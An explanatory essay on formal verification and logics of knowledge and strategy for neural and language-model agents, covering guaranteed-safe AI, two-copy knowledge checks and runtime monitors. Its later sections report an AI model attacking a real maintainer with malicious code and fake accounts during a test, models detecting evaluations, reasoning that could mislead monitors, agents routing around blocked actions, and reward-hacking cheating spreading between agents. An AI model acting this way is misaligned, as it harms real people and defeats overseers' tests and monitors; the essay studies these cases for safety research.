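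We can test a formula by breaking the system on purpose. If the check still succeeds after we reverse the controller's outputs, the formula probably doesn't express the property we care about.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can extend beyond carts and pendulums. In the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should come with a proof of safety. Such a proof requires a safety specification, a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The co-authors include Halpern, whose work on knowledge came up earlier, and Barrett, who helped develop CLIPPER.

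Their case starts from the limits of testing. A highly capable system may end up in situations no tester thought of, or may behave differently when tested. When a single failure could be catastrophic, we want an argument that covers every case. The world model used in that argument can be inexact. Like the two lines around the sine, it can leave open whatever we are unsure about, as long as it contains what really happens.

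Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal verification will not give us strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Proofs apply to symbols, and for the threats that worry people most, we lack both sufficiently accurate models and the measurements to go with them. For a proof that a newly designed molecule is harmless, an accurate model would have to cover the chemistry of the human body in great detail. A cautious model would have to allow every reaction we cannot rule out. This would keep any proof sound, but the model would probably allow harm from almost any molecule, so we could be unable to prove even a harmless one safe.

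Supporters can reply that many useful systems work in narrower settings. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the British research agency ARIA, is aimed at applications in fields such as energy, where engineers already have working models. A monitor can also compare the running system with the model and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. This works only if the monitor detects the divergence in time and a safe backup exists.

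Another reply is to stop relying on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also from 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues keep many hypotheses about the world, weigh them by the evidence and block an action if a sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts harm. Their guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered, which the critics doubt in an open setting.

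The results so far favour the critics on open settings. The drone from the closed-loop benchmarks is too hard for current tools in discrete time, even though its equations are known, and a city street is far more complicated and has no known equations. In settings with good models, the supporters have the better argument, because a model that encloses the real system's behaviour gives a guarantee that testing cannot.

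### Cheaper proofs and the models they need

Until recently, another objection was that the proofs themselves took too much work. The work required is now falling quickly. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Keles puts the output at a billion lines in the proof language Rocq.

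Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why language models are suited to writing proofs. Nonsense from the model does no harm, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. We have to trust only the checker, whereas most neural network verifiers require us to trust the whole program.

The checker cannot determine whether the proof is about the right thing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems establish that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, when given inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. This guarantee is valuable for security, but a library that decompresses files incorrectly could also satisfy it.

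Claude could write these proofs because a good model was available. The designers of RISC-V specified what each instruction does, and manufacturers build chips to match. Nobody has written such a specification for traffic or the human body. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the complete run of a program on x86, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Both projects work on compiled code, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs.

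AI can also write models and specifications, but less reliably. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a model of a particular program that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original research paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with the program. Leading language models wrote specifications that were almost always correct in form but scored only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

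Companies that use these tools describe similar difficulties. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the definitions and statements that people have to trust were harder to write than the proofs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* warns that proving a design correct can still miss bugs when the program differs from the design.

For software, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the model mechanically, using a verified or independently tested translator. A simpler check is to run the program and the model on the same inputs and compare the results. No translator can turn a road or a pendulum into equations, so for physical systems we can only record real runs and check whether the model allows each one. A run that the model does not allow reveals a gap, but no number of matching runs proves that there are none.

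## What specifications about knowledge and strategy can say about today's AI agents

MCMAS was built to check formulas about what agents know, but none of the specification languages for neural agents (bounded CTL, bounded ATL\* and LTL with linear inequalities) has a knowledge operator. There seems to be no published method for checking such formulas on agents with neural parts.

Specifications about knowledge hardly matter for the earliest neural models. The agent receives the whole state of its environment, so no two states look the same to it, and it knows every fact that is true. These specifications start to matter once the agent perceives its environment through a neural network. In the neural interpreted systems of Akintunde and colleagues, for example, an agent has access only to its private state and a percept.

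### Checking knowledge with two copies of the system

Take the requirement AG(p → K_i φ), which means that whenever p is true, agent *i* knows φ. By the definition of knowledge, it is false exactly when there are two reachable states in which *i* has the same local state, with p true in one and φ false in the other. To search for such a pair, we can write the constraints for the system twice, with separate variables, and link the two copies:

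1. Copy A starts in an initial state and runs for *m* steps.
2. Copy B starts in an initial state, possibly a different one, and runs for *n* steps.
3. Agent *i* has the same private state and percept at the end of A as at the end of B.
4. p is true at the end of A, and φ is false at the end of B.

Existing MILP encodings for neural agents cover everything here except the link between the copies, which adds one linear equation for each number in the local state. If no program with *m* and *n* up to *k* has a solution, the requirement holds when only runs of up to *k* steps are considered.

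Suppose a car is between 8 and 20 metres from an obstacle and drives 4 metres closer at each step. Its perception network has a single unit, which turns the distance d into the percept ReLU(5 − d). The percept is therefore 0 unless the obstacle is closer than 5 metres. We require that whenever the obstacle is at most 6 metres away, the car knows that it is less than 7 metres away. If d is the distance in copy A and e the distance in copy B, the program for one step is:

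- 8 ≤ d₀ ≤ 20 and 8 ≤ e₀ ≤ 20
- d₁ = d₀ − 4 and e₁ = e₀ − 4
- ReLU(5 − d₁) = ReLU(5 − e₁)
- d₁ ≤ 6 and e₁ ≥ 7

One solution is d₀ = 9.5 and e₀ = 12. After one step the distances are 5.5 and 8 metres, and the percept is 0 in both cases. The requirement is false, because a car 5.5 metres from the obstacle cannot rule out that it is 8 metres away. If the constant were 7 instead of 5, the percept would be at least 1 in copy A and 0 in copy B, so the program would have no solution.

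The requirement does not mention percepts, so we don't have to decide in advance which percept should count as a warning. Before anyone has written a braking rule, the check shows whether the percept carries enough information for some such rule to work.

If the solver finds a pair of states, the failure is real however long the system runs. If it finds none, a state after *k* + 1 steps might still look the same to the agent as an earlier one, so that the agent lacks the knowledge in that earlier state. Including a step counter in the local state prevents this, because two states can then look the same only after the same number of steps. The counter also reduces the number of programs from (*k* + 1)² to *k* + 1.

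Two copies need twice as many binary variables, so in the worst case a network with 100 undecided ReLU units has 2²⁰⁰ patterns to consider at each step instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The problem remains in coNP, like bounded safety, because a pair of runs is still a short counterexample.

Real-valued percepts cause a different difficulty. If a network returns 0.7312 at one distance and 0.7313 at another, requiring exact equality makes the two distances distinguishable, and the car "knows" the distance almost perfectly. It is more realistic to treat percepts as indistinguishable when they differ by at most some tolerance ε, which takes two linear inequalities to express. In the version of the example with the constant 7, the requirement stays true for any ε below 1. However, this relation is not transitive. With a tolerance of 1, the percept 0 is indistinguishable from 0.9, and 0.9 from 1.8, but 0 is distinguishable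 from 1.8. An agent may then know φ without knowing that it knows φ. Networks that return one of a few classes, such as the advice in VerticalCAS, avoid the problem.

Nested knowledge needs more copies. The formula AG(p → K_i K_j φ) fails when a chain of two links leads from a state where p holds to one where φ does not, so its encoding has three copies. For common knowledge, the chain can be any length, so no fixed number of copies is enough in general.

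Ignorance is harder to check than knowledge. The formula AG ¬K_e φ fails if there is a state such that φ is true in every reachable state that looks the same to *e*. A single MILP can search for one pair of runs, but it cannot express a condition on all of those states.

### The connection with hyperproperties

Security researchers have long compared runs in this way. In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a property of a whole set of runs, which can't be checked one run at a time. Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk had already described the two-copy technique for programs in 2004, under the name self-composition. In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues used two copies of a neural network to check whether a small change to any input can change the output a lot.

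*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) brings the two traditions together. It builds on LTL with a knowledge operator, where an agent knows φ if φ is true on every run that has looked the same to it so far and has lasted equally long. This is perfect recall with a shared clock. In the two-copy encoding, we can get the same effect by requiring the agent's observations to match at every step instead of only at the last one, so for a fixed number of steps, perfect recall only adds equations.

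### Three senses of "the network knows"

The two-copy check uses one particular sense of "knows". People who say that a network knows φ may mean any of these:

| Sense | The network knows φ if | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | its observations rule out that φ is false | check a model of the whole system |
| Encoded | its internal activity encodes φ | train a probe to read φ from the activity |
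| Behavioural | it acts and answers as if φ were true | change φ and record what the network does |

Only the observational sense corresponds to K_i φ. In the car with the constant 7, the percept rules out a distance of 7 metres or more. But if the next layer multiplies the percept by zero, the later activity does not encode the danger and the car does not brake. Conversely, a car that always brakes acts as if danger were everywhere, whatever it observes.

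In the ideal case, encoding implies observational knowledge. The activity of a network without randomness depends only on its inputs and memory. If a probe could read φ from that activity without error in every reachable state, the inputs and memory would have to determine whether φ is true. Real probes are statistical and fall short of this ideal.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies AI agents that cheat on programming tasks. Vaid trained a probe on the open model Llama-3.1-8B to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale from 0 (the agent works alone) to 1 (the agent has been told that it may cheat), the probe's reading averaged 0.49 for agents that had seen a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" and 0.35 for agents that had seen the same cheat without a label. The confidence intervals overlap, so the effect of the label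 is uncertain. Only true statements can be known, and the instructions forbade cheating, so the agents did not know that cheating was permitted, whatever their activity encoded about permission.

### An attack that the model itself called harmful

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how far the senses can diverge in a current model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). No real harm resulted.

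To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation. On long tasks, a language model's transcript becomes longer than the model can process, so the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

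With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. When the summary also included a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

In the observational sense, the model did not know that the maintainer was real, since a sufficiently careful simulation could have produced the same text. It also did not know that the maintainer was simulated, because the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 still often argued that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues reject this argument because a human who uses such assistants would have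 the same file. In the two-copy check, the file is present in both copies, so it can't distinguish them.

K_i φ is therefore too strict a test of whether the model was aware of the harm. In the replays the maintainer really was simulated, so no amount of added information could have given the model knowledge of a real victim. The operator is more useful as a condition for acting:

AG(attack → K_i harmless)

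This means the agent attacks only if its observations rule out harm to real people. The attack in the incident violates the formula, and so does the same attack in a simulation that the agent cannot tell from reality. This supports the recommendation by Järviniemi and colleagues that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

The behavioural sense gives two conflicting results, because the model answered as if the maintainer were real but acted as if this made no difference. Six of the seven models in the experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, an engineer cannot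 verify what an agent will do from what it says about the same situation.

It is unclear whether the model's internal activity encoded the harm, because the evidence is mainly written reasoning and answers. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, the internal activity may still have encoded the harm.

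Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models recognised much more often that their alignment was being tested, which may explain part of their better results. A test shows how an agent behaves in deployment only if the agent cannot tell the test from deployment. This is a requirement about knowledge, AG(test → ¬K_i test), and it appears to be harder to meet with the newer models.

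### Defining deception and intention

The logic of MCMAS cannot describe the fake accounts as deception, although they look like it. A deceived person believes something false, but K_i φ is never true when φ is false. The logic also has no operator for what an agent intends.

Researchers at Imperial have worked on both notions. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, defines one agent as deceiving another about φ if it intentionally causes the other to believe φ, φ is false, and the deceiver does not believe φ. The paper defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. The car that always brakes would not have acted differently, so under this definition it has no belief about danger.

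Under their account of intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops further, an agent intended an outcome if the outcome was part of its reason for acting as it did. This is the case if, had the outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did, some other way of acting would have served the agent at least as well. Otherwise the outcome was a side effect.

If Mythos 5 would not have created the fake accounts had the maintainer been certain to believe anyway that many people supported the change, then it intended to create that false impression. An experiment like the AISI replays could test whether it would still have created them.

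The model claimed in writing that the maintainer was simulated. Such claims can mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident for this reason. Under the definition, the claim is deceptive only if the model wrote it partly to mislead a reader. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suspect "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task, partly because every clearly invalid argument they found supported simulation. The attack rate did not respond to information about the maintainer, so the attack gives no grounds, under the behavioural definition, for ascribing to the model any belief about whether the maintainer was real.

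These definitions need a causal model that includes the agent's goals as a utility function. Nobody has written down a utility function for a language model, so an analyst has to infer it from experiments, and different experiments may suggest different goals.

### How people check language-model agents now

Most current work on such agents avoids questions about belief and looks at their actions. A language-model agent works by calling tools, such as a program that sends email or changes a database. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, survey 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to state rules for these agents, check the agents' plans against the rules and enforce them. They treat a plan as a finite sequence of tool calls and a safety rule as a temporal formula about that sequence. For example, an agent must log in before it reads a customer's data:

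(¬read U login) ∨ G ¬read

A monitor for this rule only has to record whether a login has taken place. It sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every attempt to read before the login. In 2025, Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented AgentSpec, which lets users write such rules as a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. They report that it prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with code-writing agents.

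Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature form of enforcement. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan. It is also hard to get the rules right. When language models translated English descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the results had the right meaning, so a verifier would have checked the wrong problem in most cases.

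In a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly completed in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" in their survey. The finding comes from a single study, and they give seven of the survey's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

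Strategic logic could help here because it can express separately whether an agent can still bring about harm under a monitor and whether it can still finish its task safely. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F harm is true in a model that includes the monitor, agent *a* still has a strategy that guarantees harm. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(safe U done) is false in that model, *a* has no strategy that guarantees finishing the task safely. A rule can block a single action without determining whether either formula is true.

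### Logics of knowledge and strategy for language-model agents

A few recent papers apply these logics to language-model agents, mostly by proposing frameworks. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), a language model suggests actions and a separate symbolic guard allows or blocks them, using conditions that can refer to what agents know. Checking these conditions is decidable for a restricted language in which knowledge operators cannot be nested, so the guard could require that an agent knows a fact, but not that it knows that another agent knows it.

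*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) defines knowledge much as an interpreted system does, but uses the system's wiring diagram to determine what each agent can observe. The paper describes each round of feedback as a step towards common knowledge, but the coordinated attack problem shows that no finite number of rounds achieves it if messages can always be lost. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) instead presents a framework that learns from data how much weight to give an agent's reports, and that distinguishes knowledge from belief, which can be mistaken.

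Researchers have applied strategic logic less to these agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that no known work uses model checking to establish whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its software checks individual messages while the agents negotiate, which is faster than model checking but proves nothing about messages the agents have not yet sent.

Other researchers use language models as tools for working with the logic. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model proposes strategies simple enough for people to understand, and a model checker verifies them, which catches bad proposals. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses language models to translate English into formulas, a step that has no such check.

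### Three candidate specifications

We can treat a language-model agent as an agent in an interpreted system. Its local state is the text in its context window, including messages and tool results. When a summary replaces the full transcript, the agent forgets whatever the summary omits.

The protocol is the difficult part. A language model chooses its output at random and usually gives some probability to almost any text, so a cautious description allows the agent every action its tools permit. The model's billions of weights then no longer matter, and MCMAS can check the remaining system of ordinary programs, such as tools, permissions and logs, if it is small enough.

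| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| A secret bit does not leak | AG(¬D_Γ bit0 ∧ ¬D_Γ bit1) |
| A user learns of every deletion | AG(deleted → AF K_u deleted) |
| A group cannot cause a harm | ¬⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F harm |

The usual formula for secrecy, that an outsider never knows the secret bit, is useless here. Suppose an agent reads the bit and then writes to an outsider. The agent might write "the bit is 1" whatever the bit is, so the message doesn't rule out either value. The formula is therefore true even if the real language model would nearly always reveal the correct value.

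The formula in the table avoids this by letting Γ contain the outsider and every language-model agent whose messages can reach the outsider, directly or through others. If any of these agents reads the bit, the group has distributed knowledge of it, and the formula is false. The check needs a model of who can read what, with both values of the bit possible at the start and local states that keep everything the agents could store. MCMAS can already run this check for a small permission system. The formula is strict, because it is false even if an agent reads the bit and never reveals it. If an agent needs the bit for its work, we have to estimate how likely the agent is to leak it, as in the probabilistic definitions of Halpern and O'Neill.

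When a network without random choices handles the secret, comparing two copies can be enough. We give the copies different values of the bit, keep everything else the same and check whether the outsider can ever observe a difference. If not, the bit stays secret. But this test can reject a secure system. For example, if the network adds a random bit to the secret before sending it, the outsider's observation changes although it reveals nothing. Proving secrecy then requires flipping the random bit in the second copy as well. An engineer who can supply such a rule for matching runs replaces the problematic "every" with an ordinary search.

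**The informed user.** The proposition "deleted" becomes true when an agent deletes a file and remains true afterwards. An agent's report is not enough for the user to know that a file was deleted, because the agent could send the same report without deleting anything. The formula can be true only if the user has a more reliable source, such as a log that the deletion tool writes automatically and no agent can change.

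The model must cover the tool, the log and the path to the user's screen, with a fairness condition that the connection works again and again. MCMAS can check such a model today. For agents with small perception networks, the two-copy encoding could check a version of the formula with a deadline, in which the user must know of every deletion that took place at least five steps ago. In both cases, K_u counts the user as knowing whatever follows from the information on the screen, so a log with ten thousand entries can satisfy the formula even though no user would find the entry that matters.

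The third formula, which describes a harmless group, means only that Γ has no strategy that is sure to cause the harm whatever everyone else does. In the AISI incident, the malicious code needed the maintainer's approval. If the maintainer was free to refuse, the model could not force the harm, so the formula would be true even though the maintainer might have been fooled. To cover persuasion, Γ should include the people whom the agents might deceive or pressure. If Γ contains everyone, including the environment, the formula becomes AG ¬harm, which allows no run with the harm.

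With the default setting of MCMAS, a "true" for this formula is conclusive for the model. We can also require that no group can cause a harm without an overseer *o* knowing about it at that moment:

¬⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F(harm ∧ ¬K_o harm)

A new logic from He and colleagues can limit agents to what they can observe. It can fix uniform strategies for some agents while leaving all others unrestricted, and it includes the knowledge operators. Its worst-case complexity is the same as that of Strategy Logic with knowledge, but the paper does not describe a tool for it.

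All three checks depend on a complete list of what the agents can do. A model of the AISI test that contained only the simulated network would have had no action for creating accounts on a public website, so the proof would not have covered the actual attack. Removing internet access would have made the test safer and such a model more accurate.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some properties of groups cannot be checked even with a complete list of actions. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Many agents also saw a record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check had labelled passing code "accepted".

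| What the agents had seen | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted cheat in the team's record | 4% | 94% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 2% | 44% |

The comparison between neighbours could partly reflect other differences, such as how long the agents had been working. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that exposure causes cheating. Not every model is susceptible, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

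CTL and ATL cannot express the main finding, which is the difference between cheating rates of 4% and 94%. The formula EF cheat, which means that cheating is possible, is true with or without an accepted cheat in view, because a few agents cheat either way. Expressing the difference requires a logic with probabilities. The abstraction for swarms of any size has a similar limit. It does not count agents, so it can fail to distinguish a network with one cheater from a network with a hundred.

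Knowledge of the rule explains little either. Every agent had the rule in its instructions, and some in each group still cheated, so AG(K_i forbidden → ¬cheat_i) is false in all these groups, including agents who work alone. The groups differed in what other information they had. Among agents working alone who read an added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. The knowledge operator can express that agents have this information, but not that it tempts them to cheat.

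Influence between agents is a hyperproperty, since it depends on what an agent would have done with a different record. We can nevertheless express its absence with K by adding an artificial observer *o* who sees only agent *i*'s task and instructions:

AG(submitted_i → (K_o cheat_i ∨ K_o ¬cheat_i))

If the observer can always work out whether *i* cheated, the record made no difference. But this formula is almost always false for agents that choose at random, even if nobody influences them. A useful version would compare probabilities across different records, as Vaid's experiments do.

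The logics are better suited to the software around the agents. Vaid recommends labelling a submission as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, a rule with the same form as requiring login before reading. Timing matters for warnings too. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already labelled as accepted in the record. A model checker could verify that the software always delivers warnings before it accepts any work.

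Such rules would reduce the spread of cheating without stopping it. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. MCMAS could prove that the software hides rejected cheats from other agents, but it would take another experiment to test whether this makes the agents more honest.
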